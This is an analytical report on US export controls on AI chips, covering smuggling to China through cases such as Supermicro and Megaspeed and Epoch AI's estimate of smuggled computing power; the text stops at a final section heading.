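# AI chip export controls: diversion to China, and whether a sale abroad changes the world's supply of chips

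## What do the chip controls forbid, and how might they fail?

United States export controls on AI chips limit who outside the country may buy the most powerful AI processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Their main target is China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power that the most advanced AI models require, for both military and civilian uses.

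Critics doubt that the rules achieve much. Some argue that China gets the chips anyway, through smuggling and rented computing. Others argue that AI chips are scarce, and that if producers sell every chip they can make, banning one customer changes who buys the chips but not how many are made. Both claims are partly right, and how true each is depends on the chips, the rules and the market.

### The chips, their makers and their buyers

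An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models. That work takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and the chip does thousands of the operations at once. Many writers call it a GPU, short for graphics processing unit, because the design began as a way to draw images for video games.

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips in this dispute. Its successive generations are Ampere, which includes the A100; Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200; Blackwell, which includes the B200; and Vera Rubin. Its American rival AMD sells the MI325X, which competes with the H200. Google and Amazon design their own chips.

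All four companies outsource manufacturing, mostly to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC has almost 90% of the world's leading-edge manufacturing capacity, according to the think tank Institute for Progress in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). It makes the processors on silicon discs called wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC then joins processor and memory into a finished chip, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's own packaging process is called CoWoS. Every AI chip needs wafers, memory and packaging, so whichever is scarcest limits how many chips can be made.

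The largest buyers are American cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which fill data centres with chips and rent out much of the computing power. According to the Institute for Progress, roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Big customers in China include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The firm that buys a chip is often not the end user (the organisation that finally operates it), and the chip may pass through several resellers on the way.

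A plain count of chips can mislead, because a B200 does far more work per second than an A100. Analysts therefore convert counts to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI measures that capacity in dense 8-bit operations per second, meaning calculations on small, low-precision numbers with no credit for skipping zeros. One batch in Epoch's data holds 50,000 chips, 80% of them B200s, and comes to about 111,000 H100e. If the other 10,000 chips count as one H100 each, the 40,000 B200s supply the remaining 101,000, or about 2.5 each. Elsewhere in the data, 400 A100s come to 126 H100e, or about 0.3 each, so one B200 is worth about eight A100s.

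The unit doesn't measure memory or how fast chips pass data to one another, though both matter when thousands of chips train a single model. Nvidia took advantage of this difference between what the unit measures and what training requires in 2022.

### Licences, and how the rules changed

An export licence is BIS's permission to send a given item to a given buyer. The rules describe chips by their performance, specify which destinations require a licence, and tell officials how to treat applications. Officials either review applications case by case, weighing each on its merits, or apply a presumption of denial, refusing unless the exporter can show a strong reason for an exception. Much of what newspapers call a ban is a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, where BIS claims authority over them under the foreign direct product rule, which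 covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

The first controls on AI chips, introduced in October 2022, set one threshold for processing power and another for interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. They stopped sales to China of chips that exceeded both. Officials expected this to push Chinese customers back to the V100, a chip from 2017, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They had not realised that Nvidia could alter a chip after manufacturing it. Nvidia blew tiny electrical fuses on finished A100s to cut their interconnect speed to below the threshold without reducing their processing power. It sold these chips in China as the A800, and later sold a lightly re-engineered H100 there as the H800.

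BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with new thresholds that covered both models. In the year before that, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China passed $9 billion, though some of those sales were of chips with little use in AI. Nvidia developed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20 too, which halted sales. It reversed course in July, but Epoch AI notes that the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports itself.

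BIS loosened the controls more substantially in January 2026. It began reviewing exports of chips up to the level of the H200 and the MI325X case by case, replacing what EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes as an effective presumption of denial. The conditions include proof that American customers would lose no supply. The chips must pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they do.

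By November 2026 that opening had led to many licences but little trade. BIS had approved the sale of more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). But Beijing was restricting H200 imports, and on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent, AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Sales of the most advanced chips, including Blackwell, are still not allowed.

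The newest rule covers chips that never enter China. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese firm could therefore lawfully use a data centre in Malaysia, for example, even if its chips could not lawfully be shipped to China. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) says the change is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

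The same rule requires licences for AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. It also removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

### The argument from leaks

The case that chips reach China regardless has four steps.

1. Chinese firms want restricted chips enough to pay well above the lawful price.
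2. Smugglers, front companies and foreign data centres can supply them, either with the chips or with the use of them.
3. American officials cannot close these routes as fast as new ones open.
4. Chinese firms therefore end up with about as much computing power as they would have had with no controls.

The fourth step amounts to the claim that the chip controls do not bind, which in economics means that lifting them would not change what people do.

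There is evidence for the early steps. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power there. Before the November rule, the controls also left China free to rent computing power. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to close this gap, told Congress that it gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

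The fourth step is the hard one to establish. Epoch's figure of 660,000 is a third of China's stock but only about 3% of the world's, and neither fraction shows how well the controls work. That depends on how many chips Chinese firms would have bought in an open market. Suppose a company buys 2,000 chips from a smuggler at 50% above the normal price, when it would otherwise have ordered 10,000 from Nvidia. Some chips have leaked, but the controls have still left the company with 8,000 fewer than it wanted.

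Some supposed evidence of leaks instead shows that the rule was badly drawn. Many commentators took the success of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as proof that the controls had failed. But DeepSeek said it had trained V3, released a month earlier, on H800s, which Nvidia had sold to China lawfully. CSIS attributes much of the company's success to the flawed thresholds of 2022, though it grants that DeepSeek may also have had banned chips. It also cites reporting that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were on sale, because these lawful chips were nearly as good as the banned ones. The volume of smuggling is therefore an awkward measure of failure, because tightening a lax rule gives people more reason to smuggle.

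### The argument from full order books

The second case rests on scarcity and would hold even if nobody smuggled anything.

1. Over the next several months, the supply of wafers, memory and packaging fixes the number of AI chips that factories can finish.
2. At current prices buyers want more chips than that, so producers sell every one.
3. If one buyer does not take a chip, another will.
4. A sale abroad therefore changes who holds the chips and not how many exist.

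Suppose factories can finish 100 chips in a quarter, buyers outside China want 130, and Chinese buyers want 30. Under a ban, the buyers outside China get all 100. If the government allows sales and the Chinese orders are filled in full, the other buyers get 70. The producer sells 100 chips in both cases. But if demand outside China falls to 70, a ban leaves capacity for 30 chips idle, and allowing sales to China leads to the production of 30 chips that nobody else wanted. The whole argument therefore depends on the second premise, excess demand.

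People on opposite sides of the policy can argue from limited supply. A supporter of the ban can answer Nvidia's complaints about lost business by saying that the company will sell the same chips to someone else. (The loss would not be exactly zero, since Chinese bidders might have pushed the price up.) A critic of licensed sales can say that each H200 for China comes out of another customer's allocation. Both can cite an episode from early 2026. Nvidia had built about 250,000 new H200s for Chinese customers by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing's import approvals. It used the manufacturing capacity for Vera Rubin chips for American buyers instead, which suggests that losing the Chinese orders need not have cost it much. The Institute for Progress treats the switch as evidence that the 250,000 H200s had used capacity that American customers would otherwise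 have had. It calls such conditions "zero-sum".

The argument alone cannot show that a ban is pointless, because the controls exist to influence who holds the chips and, according to the fourth step, they can. It counts only against the further claim that selling to China adds to the world's stock of AI chips, or that refusing to sell reduces it. The first premise also holds only in the short term. Capacity is fixed for months, but manufacturers can expand it over two to four years, and they may build more if they expect Chinese orders. Chips already in a warehouse are a separate case, because selling them uses no new capacity.

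Both arguments are also hard to hold at full strength. If leaks already gave Chinese firms all the computing power they wanted, a licensed sale would replace a smuggled one and take no more chips from American customers. Anyone who fears that H200 exports will leave American companies short must therefore believe that the controls work at least partly.

### Diversion and displacement

Writers on these two questions use the word "diversion" differently. Epoch AI uses it for chips leaving legitimate supply chains and reaching smugglers. BIS uses it in much the same way when it writes that Malaysia and the other four countries in its new rule "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Under the Institute for Progress's definition, diversion can be legal, since it occurs when Chinese orders delay American ones or use up capacity that would have made comparable or better chips for American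 customers.

Diversion and displacement are separate events. Diversion happens when a controlled chip reaches a user or country barred from having it. Displacement happens when a producer serves one buyer and so has fewer chips, or less capacity to make them, for another.

A Malaysian company that buys 1,000 B200s and secretly trucks them to a port for shipment to Shenzhen is engaged in diversion. If Alibaba receives 1,000 newly made H200s under a valid licence while an American cloud company waits longer for its Blackwells, that is displacement. The smuggled B200s may involve displacement too, if another customer was in the queue for them. A Chinese firm that rents chips in a foreign data centre diverts nothing, since the chips stay where they are, but it may well displace another tenant. The Institute for Progress finds "strong evidence" that making new H200s for China would divert capacity,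 but this is a drawback of lawful trade and has no bearing on how many chips smugglers move.

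## How do restricted chips reach China?

In the best-documented cases, a buyer openly ordered servers containing the chips from an American company, paid for them, and took delivery in a country where the sale was lawful. The crime was lying about who would use the servers and then shipping them on to China, out of the seller's sight.

### From Nvidia to the end user

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips to firms that build servers, such as Dell and Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), which is based in San Jose, California. An AI server typically holds eight of these chips and weighs more than 100 kilograms. The server maker sells it to a distributor or directly to a cloud firm.

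Nvidia knows the server maker it supplies well and can ask which customer an order is for. The checks are weakest when the server maker sells to that customer. Its compliance staff check the buyer before shipping, but much of the paperwork they check comes from the buyer, including a statement of who the end user will be. If that statement is false, the sale looks lawful in everyone's files, including Nvidia's.

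The American companies have no part in what happens after delivery. The buyer can pass the servers to a freight firm, which can take them to another port, and a reseller in China can sell them to a company that neither Nvidia nor the server maker has heard of. Someone from the manufacturer or BIS may visit the buyer's warehouse, perhaps months after the servers arrived.

Some of the seller's own people may know the chips' real destination and hide it from their colleagues. American prosecutors say this happened at Supermicro.

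### The Supermicro case

In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a March 2026 press release from the US Department of Justice, prosecutors alleged that the scheme involved two senior people at the company, both working with brokers who had customers in China. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office.

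Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 from there. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for the trip to China. Supermicro had no licence to export them there. Prosecutors say that, to get the orders past Supermicro's compliance staff, the defendants and Company-1 produced false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

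According to the March release, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Press reports often mistake that figure for the value of the smuggled goods. The release has a firm figure for shipments to China only from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers went there. The total was probably much higher. At around $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $510 million would buy about 1,700, but prosecutors say the defendants used thousands of non-working replicas to stand in for servers that had already left.

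The replicas were for inspectors. Supermicro audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented in August 2025, and prosecutors have published photographs of the replicas set out for its auditors. Some of them were allegedly used again for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and another man preparing them.

The scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), a digest of a Reuters report. BIS banned the A800 and H800 that month. One scheme's timing is weak evidence, but it fits the view that large-scale smuggling took off once those chips could no longer be sold to China legally.

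On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

| Defendant | Role, according to prosecutors | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Supermicro co-founder who directed orders through Company-1 | Arrested in March 2026; pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
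| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | General manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office who directed orders with Liaw | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker and "fixer" who prepared the replica servers | Arrested in March 2026; pleaded guilty in October |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Chinese executive who financed purchases and coordinated shipments | Fugitive |

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, conspiracy to smuggle goods, conspiracy to defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice. His plea makes it very hard to argue that the affair was a misunderstanding, but it does not prove the case against Liaw, and no jury has yet heard the evidence. Liaw's trial was due in November 2026, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it was delayed until March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed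 that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. The company blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors describe the compliance team as one of the targets of the deception, which is broadly consistent with the company's explanation. If they are right, people on Supermicro's sales side knew all along where the servers were going.

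### Megaspeed

Shao's indictment connects the Supermicro case to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud firm that American officials had been investigating separately. In three years, Megaspeed went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia, according to press figures cited in Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026).

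Suspicion of Megaspeed rests partly on some 50,000 Nvidia chips that are unaccounted for. The company imported at least 136,000, and Nvidia's own count found about 86,000. The missing chips are not necessarily in China. Some could have been in storage, in transit, or at sites the counters did not visit, and Megaspeed could have sold some to lawful buyers. But a cloud firm makes its money by running chips, so it should be able to say where they are when more than a third of those it imported are missing from a count.

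Megaspeed denies any smuggling. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected or reviewed it over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. Those inspections are some evidence in its favor, but they can only clear the machines that inspectors saw, and only if those machines were real. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that thousands of machines in Company-1's warehouses were replicas. Megaspeed's record may be perfectly good, but those allegations have made a clean inspection less reassuring than it was in 2025.

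The American investigation into Megaspeed began in 2024. The Commerce Department started it and later handed it to the Justice Department, according to New York Times reporting summarised by China Money Network. Singapore is separately investigating the company over suspected corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers.

The choice of offence is typical of Singapore, which does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but does punish people who lie to suppliers. In February 2025, it charged three men with fraud in a separate case, over false statements about who would use Dell and Supermicro servers that Singaporean officials valued at about $390 million. So a country on the route can act against smugglers, but only if someone deceived a seller. A buyer whose supplier knew the truth might have committed no crime there.

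In December 2026, US prosecutors alleged that Shao financed servers that Megaspeed and its customers wanted and organised their transport to China, The Straits Times reports. They describe Shao as the owner and chief executive of a Chinese electronics company with links to Megaspeed and the Chinese military. The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls this the Trump administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed helped to smuggle chips. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which said in November that its business was "legitimate and lawful".

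One episode in the indictment shows that blacklisting a customer by name achieves little if the customer can order through another company. Supermicro stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the charges and other news reports, Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Supermicro's compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a company in Japan, a country that raises few suspicions, order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

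At eight chips per server, that order comes to more than 8,000 chips, a large number for one transaction. Even if the case ends in a conviction, the order would account for only about a sixth of the 50,000 chips missing from the count.

### A guilty plea in Texas

The most reliable dollar figures come from a smaller case involving Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu. Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Federal prosecutors in Houston, who announced the pleas that December, said that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using false paperwork to disguise the goods and their recipients. Investigators traced more than $50 million of the scheme's funding to China.

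At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million of attempted exports would amount to about 5,000 chips. Fewer than that will have arrived, because the authorities intercepted some of the goods. Still, a small firm with no role in making servers and no known ally inside Nvidia could handle orders of this size, which suggests that smuggling does not depend on a few corrupt insiders.

### What public records catch

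Criminal cases reveal only schemes that somebody has investigated. C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington that studies illicit trade, looked for other schemes in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. In its report, Kondi describes three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

In the first route, universities and research institutes buy the chips themselves. Between July 2025 and January 2026 they bought at least 56, worth $1.7 million, through companies without credentials and as parts of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. The quantity is tiny, enough to fill seven servers, but this is the only route where official documents name the end user, whom everyone earlier in the supply chain claims not to know.

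The second pathway runs through traders in Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS found 50 shipments from those countries to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, slightly less than the price of one new eight-chip server.

The third pathway C4ADS describes is opaque ownership. Its example is Megaspeed, whose complex ultimate ownership may have ties to China. Opaque ownership is a way to hide who is behind a shipment rather than a separate route for the chips. Servers can go to a real data centre that is inspected, and the seller may still not know who paid for them or who can order them moved.

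All 50 shipments together are worth less than a thirtieth of the $510 million that prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants moved in a few weeks. C4ADS's method explains most of the difference. The group counted only chips that a document mentioned explicitly, and its procurement records cover about six months. Public institutions publish tender documents, but private technology companies need not disclose what they buy. Trade data identify a chip only when the shipper describes it honestly, and smugglers use unmarked boxes and false paperwork to hide chips. The records are therefore most likely to reveal small or careless traders, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

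These figures therefore don't support an estimate of the national total. They are more useful as evidence that the trade has many small participants as well as a few large ones, and that it was still going on in January 2026.

### A legal market inside China

Chinese buyers leave such records because they have little reason not to. Exporting the chips to China breaks American law, but lawyers told the Financial Times in 2025 that buying and selling them inside China is legal if the importer has paid the duties.

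Reporters have found sellers without much trouble. In August 2024 the New York Times described a busy trade around the electronics markets of Shenzhen, the manufacturing city next to Hong Kong. Representatives of 11 companies told the paper they sold or transported banned Nvidia chips. One vendor described a $103 million delivery from Hong Kong of servers containing more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. That is about $50,000 a chip, well above the usual price abroad.

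The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the US tightened its rules on the H20. By then the market had moved on to newer hardware, and the B200 was the most popular chip. Distributors in several provinces offered it in ready-built racks of eight for about 50% more than the American price, and some advertised on social media. If the Supermicro allegations are right, a single scheme supplied about half of that $1 billion in roughly three weeks, so the estimate was probably low.

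Reuters found about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen that repaired banned Nvidia chips, one of which said it handled up to 500 a month. Some of this work isn't evidence of smuggling, because Chinese companies could legally buy A100s until the autumn of 2022. But Nvidia never had permission to sell the H100 in China, and the steady supply of broken H100s implies that a large number are in use there.

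Dealers' claims are not fully reliable. Resellers have an incentive to exaggerate their stock, and several firms may offer the same batch of servers, each hoping to broker the sale. But the evidence for an open market with quoted prices, delivery and repairs does not depend on any one dealer telling the truth.

The market within China also makes the final sale the least transparent. A Chinese company can buy restricted servers from a domestic distributor with an ordinary invoice, without dealing with a smuggler or knowing how the servers crossed the border. An American investigator who found the chips in the company's data centre would still have to trace them back through sellers who have broken no Chinese law and have no duty to help.

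### What Nvidia says it knew

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons, and said that customers policed themselves because they wanted to keep buying.

Huang's claim was too strong even when he made it. The New York Times had published its investigation nine months earlier, Singapore had charged three men, and Supermicro had cut off Megaspeed. Prosecutors now say $510 million worth of servers went to China in the weeks before he spoke. His point about weight did little to support the claim, because the two-ton systems are full racks of 72 chips, and most of the known smuggling involves servers a fraction of that size, which travel as ordinary freight.

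By late 2026, Huang no longer said that there was no evidence of diversion. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he acknowledged that smuggling was too complex for any one company to stop. He said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. He added that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so, and that he wanted "to get to the bottom of this" after recent press reports.

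Huang's December 2026 claim is much easier to defend than his May 2025 claim, because it describes what Nvidia had believed rather than what had happened to the chips. It could be true even if every chip in the Supermicro case went to China.

Nvidia's defence is partly persuasive. It rarely sells directly to the firm that ends up with the chips, and Patel notes that it has repeatedly argued that it cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels. Huang told the senators that a global team vets potential sales for warning signs, and that the company has since added compliance positions and software to detect smuggling. In Megaspeed's case, Nvidia carried out its own inspections instead of relying only on the customer's word. It is cooperating with the government, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke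 the law.

Nvidia expressed more confidence than its checks could justify. In November 2026 it still said that the claims about Megaspeed had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". A month later Huang promised to investigate them, and five days after his testimony prosecutors made their accusation. Nvidia has also delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export control violations, according to The Straits Times.

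Huang's assurances are harder to accept because of his personal connection to the customer. He has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive and resigned over it in November, but the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. He told the committee that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information, but Senator Elizabeth Warren said he had "repeatedly lied" to justify his chip sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

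Under American export regulations, a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and the authorities may infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoided finding out. So a seller that sincerely trusts a customer can still be in trouble if it ignored good reasons for doubt.

Supermicro stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list that June, according to Inquisitr. A company may drop a customer for reasons unrelated to smuggling, such as unpaid bills. But if Nvidia acted because it suspected diversion, investigators will want to know when it first suspected this and how many chips reached Megaspeed through other server makers before June.

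## How many chips have been smuggled?

Nobody has a count of the chips smuggled into China, so researchers start from the smuggling that has come to light and guess how much stayed hidden. In April 2026, Epoch AI made the most detailed estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 and a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

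A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain outside China and then find a buyer in China. Epoch therefore estimated the total in two ways. The estimate based on alleged cases of diversion had a median of about 530,000 H100e, and the one based on the resale market in China had a median of about 700,000.

### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion estimate begins with a list of twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, which Epoch took from indictments and press investigations.

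| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia and Li Ming | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Eight smaller cases | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Epoch's total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The figures are rounded, so the columns don't add up exactly. Epoch values the case of Aperia, a Singaporean cloud firm, at $250 million and Li Ming's at $140 million, which together match the $390 million that Singaporean officials gave for their fraud case. The smallest entry is for a college student with six chips.

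Some chips on the list may never have reached China, and the list can't include smugglers whom nobody has accused. Epoch corrects for both problems:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × accuracy of the allegations ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch's middle values are 80% for accuracy and about 25% for detection. These give 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or about 900,000 H100e, far above Epoch's median of 530,000.

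Most of the gap comes from uncertainty about the two big cases. Prosecutors say most of the servers Company-1 ordered went to China, so Epoch counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth. For Megaspeed, it counts between zero and all 50,000 of the missing chips. If both cases are at the midpoint of their ranges, the list's total falls from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e, and the formula gives about 610,000. Uncertainty about the smaller cases and the exact distribution within each range presumably account for the rest of the gap.

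Epoch ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain input from its range and calculates the total. The median and the 90% interval describe these totals. However, you can see which input matters most from the formula alone.

| Detection rate | All cases at face value | Two big cases at mid-range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
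| 60% | 380,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

The simulation's 90% interval for the diversion side runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate, as in the last column, gives nearly the same range, so most of the uncertainty on this side comes from the detection rate.

Epoch's report gives two different ranges for that crucial input. The main text gives 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used the range in the note. Epoch used lognormal distributions elsewhere in the model, and the median of such a distribution is the geometric mean of the two ends of its range. That is 24.5% for a range of 10% to 60%, but 28% for a range of 10% to 80%. The discrepancy has little effect on the median, but a reader who takes 80% as the upper limit will think low totals are more likely than they are in the model.

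### How much rests on two cases

Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost 90% of the list. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers went to China in the spring of 2025, which is about 29,000 H100e at Epoch's conversion rate. If those were the only Supermicro servers that reached China, and Megaspeed smuggled nothing, the list would fall to about 59,000 H100e. With the detection rate still at 25%, the formula would then give about 190,000 instead of 900,000.

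Most of the Supermicro servers probably left Thailand. Press reports identify the buyer as OBON, a little-known firm in Bangkok. Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling, notes in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that $2.5 billion worth of servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total. OBON is unlikely to have been running a large fraction of the country's data centres without anyone noticing.

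The evidence on Megaspeed is much weaker, since nobody has shown that the missing chips crossed a border. Epoch's range of zero to 50,000 chips seems fair, but about 55,000 H100e in the mid-range list, more than a quarter of its total, therefore comes from taking the midpoint between two incompatible accounts.

The Texas case shows how allegations can overstate the number of chips that reached China. Hao Global exported or tried to export very roughly 5,000 chips, but Epoch lists only 1,776, the number believed to have reached China according to the plea deal. Counting all 5,000 would have overstated that number almost threefold. Epoch avoided this mistake where it had a plea deal, but for most of its list it has only an accusation or a newspaper story.

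The cases could also overlap. In April 2026 Epoch treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate, and noted reports that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres. The charges against Shuwei Shao have since connected the two cases. Epoch's two largest entries now look like parts of one network, so a mistake about that network could affect both. The connection doesn't prove that Epoch counted any chip twice, because the servers ordered through a Japanese company may appear in neither of its figures.

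### From vendors in China to a total

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch took both inputs for 2024 from an earlier model by Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

The vendor count comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation of July 2024, which found more than 70 distributors advertising online and reached 25 of them. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) reasoned that the true number might be half or double that, and used a range of 38 to 150. The number could be lower because some vendors might have had nothing to sell or run several shops, and higher because the biggest vendors might not have advertised.

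Epoch assumed that the average vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The geometric mean of that range is about 1,560 chips a year. Multiplying it by about 75 vendors, the geometric mean of Epoch's range for the number of vendors, gives about 118,000 chips. Because some firms arrange their own smuggling without a vendor, Epoch guessed that only 82% of smuggled chips are sold through vendors. Dividing 118,000 by 0.82 gives an estimate of about 144,000 chips smuggled in 2024.

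Epoch's simulation gives a higher total than this sketch, mainly because very large vendors raise the total more than very small ones lower it. A vendor selling ten times the middle amount adds about 14,000 chips, while one selling a tenth of it subtracts about 1,400. Epoch varied each vendor's sales individually but also applied a common shock to all of them, because it assumed that good and bad years affect the whole market.

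The inputs for 2025 are less certain because fewer reporters counted vendors that year. Epoch therefore widened its range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200. It also raised the upper limit on sales per vendor for April to July, when the United States was blocking the H20. The Financial Times had reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period, which would have been nearly impossible under the old limit. The resulting median for both years is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

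The weakest input is sales per vendor. Grunewald and Fist added up the press reports and found an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, which is the bottom of their range. With 75 vendors selling 200 chips each, the total for 2024 would be only 15,000.

They had reason to estimate more than 15,000 chips, because reporters had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800. Those three orders alone would make up more than half of a 15,000-chip market, and reporters are unlikely to have come across that much of the trade in three conversations. Still, raising the estimate from 15,000 to well over 100,000 depends on a guess about how many large deals nobody saw. The resale method avoids an explicit detection rate, but setting the upper end of a range requires the same guess.

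Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces for smuggled chips and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on one site stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives about 98,000 chips on sale in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake, and use them mainly as evidence that a market exists.

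### How 530,000 and 700,000 became 660,000

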